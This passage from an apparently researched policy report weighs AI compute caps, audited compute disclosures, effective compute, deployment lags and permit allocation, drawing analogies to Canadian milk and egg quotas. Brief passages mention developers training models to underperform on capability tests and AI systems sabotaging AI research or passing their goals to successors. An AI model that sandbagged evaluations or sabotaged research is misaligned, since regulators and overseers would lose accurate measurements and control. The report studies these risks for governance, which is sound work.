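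Before the guidelines came out, Erben and colleagues recommended counting everything that directly contributes to the weights of a released model, unless a specific exclusion applies. Under that rule, a failed run doesn't count if the developer discards its weights. This makes sense for a threshold meant to identify powerful models, but a cap meant to slow research should include failed runs because companies learn from them.

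Small experiments should count for the same reason. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the big training runs would let companies keep improving their methods. The unused improvements would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capability when the regulator approved a run. Other countries could also steal the improvements before then.

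An aggregate cap avoids some of the difficulties of counting per model. If the regulator counts every chip-hour a company uses for research, it doesn't need to know which model generated the synthetic data or which runs failed. It still has to separate research from the company's other computing, which is the hardest part.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* adds a warning about incentives.

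The 2025 paper argues that a counting standard should be hard to game and should not discourage companies from managing risks responsibly. If safety tests used up quota, for example, a company could save quota by testing less.

### Converting one chip into another

The simplest way to convert chips into H100-equivalents is to compare peak speeds, but a chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

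A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get up to twice as much training out of each chip-hour. If its quota is counted in chip-hours, it can then do more training under the same quota, much as a farmer whose quota is counted in hens can produce more eggs with a better breed. A quota counted in operations would allow no extra training, though the switch would still save time and money.

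Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs finished models. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, so one with fast arithmetic and slow memory is idle much of the time. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for the research group Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

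The choice of measure makes a large difference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator who allowed 2.6-fold growth in operations would have let the capacity to run agents grow by a factor 77% larger. This matters for a research cap because AI agents do a growing share of the research.

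### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project published Larsen and Dean's plan in November 2026. The organization calls the plan's audited compute reports "verified compute allocation disclosures." Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in four steps.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours. For a research job, the log also records who owns it, the code and data it uses, and any AI agent that started it. For a job that runs a finished model, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

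Next, the company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its compute is idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment that isn't running yet. Larsen and Dean give an example of the result, before and after a company moves compute out of capabilities research:

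| Use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report also describes about 30 randomly sampled projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear.

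A sample of 30 would be good at catching widespread mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%. But readers would also have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

Larsen and Dean want the reports to carry legal consequences. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them into financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. They expect executives who face that liability to check the figures carefully themselves.

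In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and confirming that the company has no other compute. The second part requires a full inventory of the company's chips, including any it rents, and probably inspections of data centres. Some technology that would help auditors is still in development. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy.

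Larsen and Dean think their basic procedure would not work against companies determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even for those companies. The effect on the cap depends on whether that 6% is a share of all the company's compute or only of its research compute. In the first case, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Under the square-root rule in Gan's models, its research would go about 18% faster than it would at the cap. In the second case, the true figure would be at most about 16%, and the cap would work almost as intended.

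Nobody has run the full procedure yet, but Anthropic has published some of the numbers it would produce. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes figures for one week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

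Financial filings offer a rough check on such figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. This split broadly fits Larsen and Dean's example, although shares of spending can differ from shares of GPU-hours because a company may pay more for some chips than for others.

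### Telling safety work from capabilities work

A laboratory can measure the fat in milk without knowing the milk's intended use, but a reviewer classifying a research job has to judge what the results will be good for. Safety research often makes AI more useful as well. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

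Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the definition isn't crisp and has many edge cases, but say the important thing is that a company can't use supposedly harmless research to make its models much more capable.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a more detailed definition and some tests for it: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename their projects to avoid the limit, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. Calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would pass all of these tests. Westover and Sheffield still prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and the public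 can keep using the models. When in doubt, they would count too much rather than too little, and they don't worry about jobs that use very little compute.

Counting too much toward the quota can hold back safety research. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that also improves capabilities has to compete for compute with projects that only improve capabilities, and the company may prefer the ones that bring in more money. The effect may be modest if most safety projects use little compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September figures, reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

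Counting too little compute toward the quota could defeat the purpose of the cap. Gan modelled a company that commits a fixed share of its compute to safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, the commitment does little harm unless the safety work also advances capabilities. If it does, exempting safety research from the cap would speed up the capabilities progress that the cap is meant to slow.

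A regulator could avoid part of this problem by restricting which AI models do the research instead of how much compute the research uses. Under a deployment lag, companies could do AI research only with models at least a set number of months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and think combining the two would be best if politically feasible. A lag would still require auditors to tell research from other work, because companies could keep using their newest models for everything else. Auditors would also have to check that no chips were secretly running a newer model.

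### Why one proposal counts only inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) describe a system that caps only the compute companies use to run models for consumers. Because it leaves research out, it avoids the question of what counts as research. They fear that a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They also point out that inference brings in much of the companies' revenue and causes a large share of AI's carbon emissions.

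Inference uses enough compute to be worth counting. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, roughly what OpenAI handled in 2025, that comes to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, not far below their figure of 10^27 for training a leading model.

They would issue the allowances in units of electrical power, such as one megawatt. A company whose chips do twice as many operations per watt could do twice as much computing with the same allowance. That suits their aims of cutting emissions and helping small, efficient companies compete with large ones. It would not suit someone who wanted to limit computing itself, for the same reason that a hen quota does not hold egg production steady.

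If the goal is to pace AI development, a cap on inference alone covers the wrong activity. A company that ran short of allowances for serving customers could move its spare chips into research, which might speed up development. It would earn less from customers and so have less money for more chips, but a company with rich investors could keep going for quite a while.

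## Why a cap on compute does not fix capability

Canadian cows give far more milk than they did when supply management began. The quota system still controls output because it limits butterfat rather than the number of cows. The farm in the previous section needed about 80 cows to fill 100 units of quota when each cow gave 1.26 kilograms of butterfat a day. If better breeding raises that to 1.5 kilograms, 67 cows are enough. The farmer can sell the other 13, and national output stays at the level dairy officials set.

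A cap on compute works like a limit on the number of cows. It limits how many operations developers can use, but researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. Egg boards, which count hens, need only small corrections, such as the cut of about 4% in the earlier example, because hens have improved much more slowly than AI methods.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the amount of compute and the quality of the methods into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the formula:

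effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the compute an older method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same result. If the new method needs a third of the compute, the gain is 3. A developer who spends 10^26 FLOP then gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, which makes methods 2^(12/8), or 2.83, times as efficient each year. Suppose a regulator had capped a developer at 10^26 FLOP a year and methods had gone on improving at that rate:

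| Year | Effective compute under a constant cap | Cap that keeps effective compute level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

To hold effective compute constant, the regulator has to cut the cap by about 65% every year. After three years, the developer is allowed less than a twentieth of the original amount. By comparison, Alberta cut milk quotas by only 3% early in the pandemic.

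Egg boards often avoid an outright cut, but an AI regulator could do so only if it had planned to let compute grow by more than 2.83 times a year. Plan A's limit of fourfold growth would leave some room to offset better methods without a cut. If the regulator instead let compute grow by the full fourfold, effective compute would grow about elevenfold a year at the 2024 rate of improvement in methods. Plan A therefore also tries to slow that improvement.

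### How fast methods improve

Newer estimates disagree widely. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's post, describes two ways of making them. Researchers can pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute over time, and draw a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and date. Both lack data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon score too close to the maximum on any given test.

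Ho now says that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Ho's current best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures for 2023–2025, but it measures how little compute later models need to match an ability that an earlier model already had. Gundlach and colleagues get a lower figure than Ho's team did for the same years.

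| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Yearly cut that keeps effective compute level |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 52% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 65% |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 90% |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 94% to 98% |

A regulator who picked the wrong row would set the cap far too high or too low. If the regulator cut the cap by 65% a year and methods improved tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. If methods improved only 2.1-fold a year, effective compute would shrink by about a quarter each year, and developers would have good reason to complain.

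The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline researchers use. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each one uses only part of its network for each token. The series seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an older design called the LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to them is zero. A law that required a regulator to cut the cap "in line with algorithmic progress" would have to specify the baseline.

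Some of the gain comes from sources other than algorithms, and Ho thinks much of it came from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold gains every year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. Companies pay billions of dollars for better training data, and a compute cap would do little to stop them from hiring more people to write and check it.

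### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation, which is more encouraging for supporters of a cap. They trained small LSTMs and Transformers with varying amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended the trend to 2023 budgets, around 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

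On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for to that switch and to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Both matter more as training runs grow. Together, the other improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and by about the same factor at every size.

If this is right, developers who can't do large runs miss most of the gains, and a cap on run size is stricter than it looks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses slightly different figures from the same research, reports that efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose training runs kept growing. For a developer held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months. At that slower rate, the regulator's yearly cut falls from 65% to 47%. Almost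 all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the Transformer, so without another advance that large, the cut could be much smaller than 47%.

But the evidence for this is thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend their trend by about five powers of ten to reach 2023. They also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.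 However, these estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea works at scale.

The two findings can be reconciled. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which even a strict cap would have allowed. But most of the Transformer's advantage appeared only when companies built much bigger versions. Under a cap on run size, researchers might therefore keep inventing methods whose full value nobody could use yet. Lifland warns about this build-up of unused improvements.

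Plan A aims to hold back better methods while letting training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^32 in 2035, but Forethought concludes that larger runs would make some of those methods easier to find. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could not overlook it for long.

### Buying capability when the model runs

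A trained model can often give a better answer if it computes for longer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Those two training amounts are also the strictest and loosest limits in the treaties discussed earlier.

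Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this trade-off against public test results. According to the summary, a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same score. However, the token counts for the science test behind this figure, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 25 times as much inference compute, Ord's example would need about 16,000 times as much, which is close to Ord's own number.

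But developers probably couldn't go that far on most tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores for models from every period levelled off as the models used more tokens. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. So training compute still limits what a model can do, though less tightly than a regulator might assume. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the problem, describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for screening models but not enough by themselves.

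An aggregate cap that counted all computing would handle this better than a limit on training runs. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model on the same chips. Under such a cap, a company could run a few very capable copies or many ordinary ones. A cap on research compute, like Larsen and Dean's, would not impose that tradeoff on customers, so a rich customer could spend heavily on a few hard problems and get results that the limits on training were supposed to postpone.

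*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute by adding their logarithms, with a weight for each. A regulator could calculate this score for a model that already had a fixed inference budget, but not when a developer asked for permission to train, because users decide later how long to run the model.

Running models is also becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the rate of improvement from the prices of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites that estimate as roughly threefold per year. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of inference compute could get about three times as much work of the same quality from its models each year as it did the year before.

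### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also save compute by training a model on the answers of a better one, a practice usually called distillation. In an early example, the smaller model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was the teacher for several smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It mostly helps developers catch up, since the student needs a better model to learn from.

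Distillation itself takes very little compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, whereas R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24, about 5,000 times as much. The smaller figure excludes the student model's own pre-training. Distillation uses less than 1% of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for training after pre-training.

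An aggregate cap would count the teacher model's training once, and any number of student models could then benefit from it. Companies could make this harder by keeping their best models to themselves or a few chosen customers. The AI Futures Project notes that a cap that slowed the leading developers would also slow their imitators a little, because the imitators would have weaker models to learn from.

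A company can also improve a model by training it on its own output. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In each round, the program played thousands of games against itself, using a lot of computing to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained its neural network to choose similar moves without the search, and the improved network guided the search in the next round. Within 36 hours the program was better than the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at a professional level even without searching.

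Ord thinks a similar loop could speed up progress in language models, but he wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet made it work for them. If it works, a regulator would have to count the compute used in every round, because the final model might seem to have taken little compute to train.

### Models last and milk doesn't

Canadians use most of their milk soon after farms produce it, so farmers have to produce each year's supply anew. Butter keeps longer, but the Canadian Dairy Commission's stock after the 2024–25 dairy year held only enough butterfat to meet the country's needs for about 11 days. If officials cut the quota, the amount of milk in shops soon falls.

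Cutting an annual AI compute quota would limit the models developers can add, but it would not remove the ones that already exist. A model is a file of weights that doesn't wear out with use, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Suppose a cap allows one large training run a year. After five years there are five models, and the latest benefits from what its developers learned from the others. If the regulator then cuts the quota to zero, companies still have all five.

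If a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can take them back. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that a model the Chinese company Moonshot released that July rivalled the leading American models on key tests.

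People need chips to run copies of a model. Ord argues that stolen or published weights become somewhat less valuable if the model needs a lot of inference to perform well, because whoever has them must still pay for the computing. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore restrict how much work all the copies could do, but an annual quota for training would not.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes Plan A for pausing software progress while countries build up huge amounts of compute. Chips last for years, so if the deal broke down, developers could use all of them at once, and AI might improve much faster than if there had never been a deal.

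### Measuring capability directly

A regulator could try to avoid these problems by capping capability itself, which would be closer to counting the milk. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring it with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives these scores for two leading models in September 2026:

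| Model | Overall index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A cap of 165 on the overall index would have banned Astra and allowed Fable, while the same cap on the software index would have done the reverse. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so a regulator who wanted to slow AI research might prefer the software index. The company whose model was banned would surely argue for the other index.

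Small differences in the score also matter. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models corresponded to 8 points, which suggests that leading models gain about 2 points a month. If so, setting the cap 2 points too high or too low would shift the permitted level by about a month.

Time horizons, the task lengths mentioned earlier, are easier to interpret. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reports that they have been doubling about every seven months on software engineering tasks. If the best model could complete two-hour tasks and the law set the limit at eight hours, developers would reach the limit in about 14 months at that rate. But a limit based on software tasks might not stop a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by being very good at biology.

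A cap would give companies a reason to manipulate the tests to get low scores. At present they want high scores, and some train their models to do well on popular tests without becoming much better at anything else. Under a cap, they could train a model to underperform, or test it with a short time to think and later run it for much longer. Ord recommends that evaluators assume a large inference budget, and the AI Futures Project suggests keeping some of the tests private.

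The regulator would also need access to unreleased models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, says that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. A cap that applied only at release would miss the models that do most to speed up that research.

Even with honest tests and full access, nobody knows a model's capability until the developer has trained it. Small trial runs give some idea of what a larger model will do, but the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe look modest in small runs and grow with scale. A regulator who relied on trial runs could therefore underestimate the methods that matter most.

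A model can also improve after it passes its test. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that individual improvements made after pre-training usually raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. The regulator would have to retest the model after each major update, and could still miss gains that users get by giving the model better tools.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as methods improve. That works for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't help much with pacing AI development, since there would always be a top 20, however capable the models became.

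### Two indirect limits on capability

The AI Futures Project has two proposals that use capability without banning every model above a certain score. One is the deployment lag mentioned earlier, which would keep a company from using its newest models in its AI research until perhaps nine months after finishing them.

The regulator can apply this rule by date, without scoring models' capabilities. If time horizons double every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40% as long as the newest model can. If faster AI research made time horizons double every month, a nine-month-old model could handle tasks only 1/512 as long. The rule therefore becomes stricter automatically when progress accelerates.

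The AI Futures Project also hopes that the delay would postpone when AI systems could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share their goals. But the rule has a loophole if an old model can receive updates. A company could train last year's model on the new one's answers and claim it was still the old model. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The regulator could restart the nine months after every update, but companies might then be slow to fix faults in the models their researchers were using.

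The other is the plan, mentioned earlier, to adjust compute limits according to capability tests. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had released the code and results, with a few exceptions, and wouldn't have to decide whether the work was really about safety. A company that used the safety research share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

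Suppose the best models were gaining 2 points a month on a capability index, and the government wanted them to gain 1. In Gan's models, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the pace means cutting the compute to a quarter. If the whole gain came from the unrestricted 5% of compute, the government would have to cut that share to 1.25%.

This is closer to how Canadian dairy officials work, since they also adjust the total as new figures arrive. But the figures for AI would arrive late. Companies may have done much of the research behind a new model months before anyone tests it, so scores could keep rising for a while after a cut. A regulator that expected quick results might cut again too soon. The regulator could shorten the delay by testing models during training, but it would need access to unfinished models.

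## Dividing the quota among producers and developers

National bodies split Canada's farm quotas among the provinces, and provincial boards split them among farms. Farmers already in business when the system began got their quota free, as Heminthavong notes, and the amounts generally followed past production. Economists call this method grandfathering.

When the total changes, a board usually changes every farm's quota by the same percentage. After a 2% increase, a farm with 200 units of milk quota gets 4 more, and a farm with 40 gets 0.8. Each farm's share of the province's quota stays the same unless farmers trade quota. Dividing growth among the provinces is more contentious. For poultry and eggs, the 1972 act requires the national agencies to consider comparative advantage (roughly, where farmers can produce most cheaply), which is open to much dispute.

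Most quota holders are in Quebec and Ontario. The two provinces had about 66% of the estimated value of all Canadian quota in 2017, and their share of output was probably higher because both cap the price of milk quota. Heminthavong counted 15,388 quota holders nationwide that year, slightly more than RBC's count of 14,699 farms.

### Buying and selling milk quota

A dairy farmer who wants to grow faster than the province's total quota has to get quota from another farmer. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Monthly trade of milk quota by province* (2025) lists nine provinces separately because farmers trade within their own province. A sale leaves the provincial total unchanged, since the buyer gains only the quota that the seller gives up.

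Alberta runs an open exchange for quota every month. Farmers send in bids and offers by a deadline, and the board finds the price at which the highest bids meet the lowest offers. Alberta Milk's *June 2026 Summary* (2026) reports that farmers offered 293.71 units and bid for 312.25. There were 39 bids of $65,000 or more and 20 offers at $65,000 or less, so 132.24 units sold at $65,000 each, even to the farmer who had bid the most, $69,550. The other 39 bids were too low and the other 24 offers were too high.

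Supply and demand can swing sharply from month to month. In February 2026, farmers bid for 470.60 units when only 44.50 were on offer, and the price was $75,000, according to Alberta Milk's *February 2026 Summary* (2026). Alberta Milk's *March 2026 Summary* (2026) shows 629.72 units on offer, bids for only 379.10, and a price of about $72,600. In July the price was $65,000, 13% below February's (Alberta Milk, 2026).

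Alberta farmers can also buy credits, which let them ship extra butterfat once without owning more quota. In July they traded about 58,000 kilograms of credits at an average of $17.28 a kilogram. At that price, a year's worth of credits to match one unit of quota would cost about $6,300, roughly a tenth of what the unit costs. An AI developer that needed extra compute for a single project might also prefer to rent a permit rather than buy one.

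### Ontario's price ceiling

Ontario caps the price on its dairy exchange at $24,000 a unit, a little over a third of the Alberta price. According to *Putting Down Roots* (Van Boekel, 2025), a law journal article on new farmers, bidders often offer the maximum, so the price can't determine who gets the quota. The board instead divides whatever is available equally among them. Each regularly gets only about 0.1 units a month, or a tenth of a cow's production, although Van Boekel takes that figure from a 2012 article. At that rate, a farmer would need 33 years to collect 40 units, which Van Boekel considers a reasonable minimum for a business. Newcomers can't start this way, because every dairy farm must hold at least ten units.

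Buyers who want quota quickly buy a whole farm. The price ceiling applies to the quota but not to the land, so they offer extra for the land to get the quota that comes with it. Nobody publishes these premiums, but Van Boekel guesses that the true price of Ontario quota is close to Alberta's, which was then about $50,000.

If an AI regulator capped the price of compute permits, developers could get around the cap in the same way. A developer that couldn't buy enough permits at the capped price could buy a struggling rival that holds permits and pay more for its shares to cover what the permits are worth above the cap.

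### Programmes for new farmers

Van Boekel estimates that a new Ontario dairy farmer needs about $2 million for quota alone, and a new chicken farmer about $2.8 million. The province's dairy and chicken boards have tried to help new farmers, first by giving them priority and then by offering them loans.

In 2009 the dairy board began giving each new entrant first claim on the exchange for a month, with the right to buy 10 to 35 units of quota at the capped price. There often wasn't enough quota for sale in a month to supply even the minimum, and farmers have reported waiting decades for their turn. The board stopped taking applications in 2021. Since January 2024 it has given each person still in the queue four months instead of one, which reduces the number it can serve each year by at least two-thirds.

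The dairy board also lends 20 units of quota to entrants who buy 20 to 30. After ten years it starts taking the loan back at 0.1 units a month, so it recovers the full amount after almost 27 years. The chicken board requires entrants to buy 4,000 units and lends them 10,000. It takes back 30% of the loan in year five, 30% in year ten and the rest in year fifteen. The loan lowers the initial quota bill by about 70%, but the entrant must still own a suitable farm.

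These programmes seem to help a small number of people a lot. According to a 2020 newspaper article that Van Boekel cites, the dairy loans started 88 producers in a decade. Newcomers to dairy have about a 2% chance of leaving within five years, whereas roughly half of all new Canadian farms close in that time. But lenders and boards screen applicants' business plans, and dairy farms are larger to begin with. Van Boekel warns that researchers haven't separated these causes, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how well the programmes work.

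Very small farms have cheaper ways to start. Quebec's egg federation holds a lottery for people who have never held quota, and winners may keep up to 500 hens. Ontario sells one-year licences to artisanal chicken farmers and charges a fee per bird. A similar licence would suit a small AI laboratory, which could try an idea without first buying a permanent right to compute.

### Grandfathering and benchmarking compute

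Regulators rarely let companies trade permits outside environmental and natural resource policy. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) lists a few exceptions, such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Most AI permit proposals therefore borrow from emissions markets, which offer several ways to hand out the first permits.

The simplest is grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi write it as

*A* = γ × *H*

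where *H* is a company's past use, γ is a fraction below one, and *A* is its allowance. This worked tolerably for farms, whose output changes slowly. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a baseline two years old would leave out some current developers altogether. If the regulator announced a future baseline instead, every company would have a reason to use as much compute as it could before then.

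For their AI cap-and-trade system, Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, the usual way to give out free emissions permits:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's current output, *B* is an industry benchmark for how much pollution each unit of output should cause, and *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1. A steelmaker that produced a million tonnes, under a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, would get 1.5 million allowances. If it emitted less, it could sell the unused allowances. The regulator can raise *C* for companies that might otherwise move abroad, or lower it to punish violations and monopolistic behaviour.

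In the AI version, *O* is the number of operations a company uses to serve customers and *B* is the power needed per operation. A company that needs exactly the benchmark power per operation gets enough allowances for its existing operations. If it doubles its operations, its allowances double, after a lag if the regulator uses a rolling average. The formula therefore rewards efficiency but does not cap total allowances.

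Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless argue that companies would use less compute. In their model, a company gains from using more operations, *x*, but each one helps less than the last. If each operation costs *a*, the company's net benefit is

*u* = −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*

where *k* describes how quickly the gains fade. The best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). Once allowances are tradable, every operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*. The cost rises to *a* + *b*, and the best choice falls to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

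For example, if *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company reduces its use from 10 operations to about 7.1. It gains if its free allowances cover more than about 8.3 operations, because it can sell the surplus. The paper's numerical experiments are graphs of these formulas for various costs and allowances. They show that use always falls and that companies with enough free allowances gain.

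However, the model sets the price *b* in advance instead of deriving it from trade. Suppose every company is like the one in the example and gets allowances for 10 operations. All would want to sell and none to buy, so the price would fall to zero and every company would go back to using 10. Allowances have value only if the total is scarce, which the benchmarking formula doesn't ensure. The formula also weakens the incentive to cut back, because a company that uses fewer operations now will get fewer allowances later.

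### Plan A's auction and dividend

According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), Plan A would auction permits for new robots and chips, and buyers could resell them. The government would pay out the auction revenue equally as a Citizen's Dividend.

In the scenario, the American dividend is $45,000 in 2032, which is plausible given the permit prices. If the number of robots quadruples to 80 million in a year, companies need 60 million new permits. At $200,000 each, these raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for each of 340 million Americans, before counting any compute permits. People would need the money, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

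Growiec and his co-authors treat the scheme as equivalent to a capital tax combined with a basic income. It would spread the income from robots and chips widely but leave their ownership concentrated. They think the scheme would be harder to avoid than an ordinary capital tax because companies would have to pay before building anything.

An auction also avoids the windfall that Canada's first quota holders received. But it favours whoever has the most money, whereas the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. The plan tries to reconcile an auction with this goal by making all AI research public, so that smaller companies at least wouldn't have to pay to rediscover the leaders' methods.

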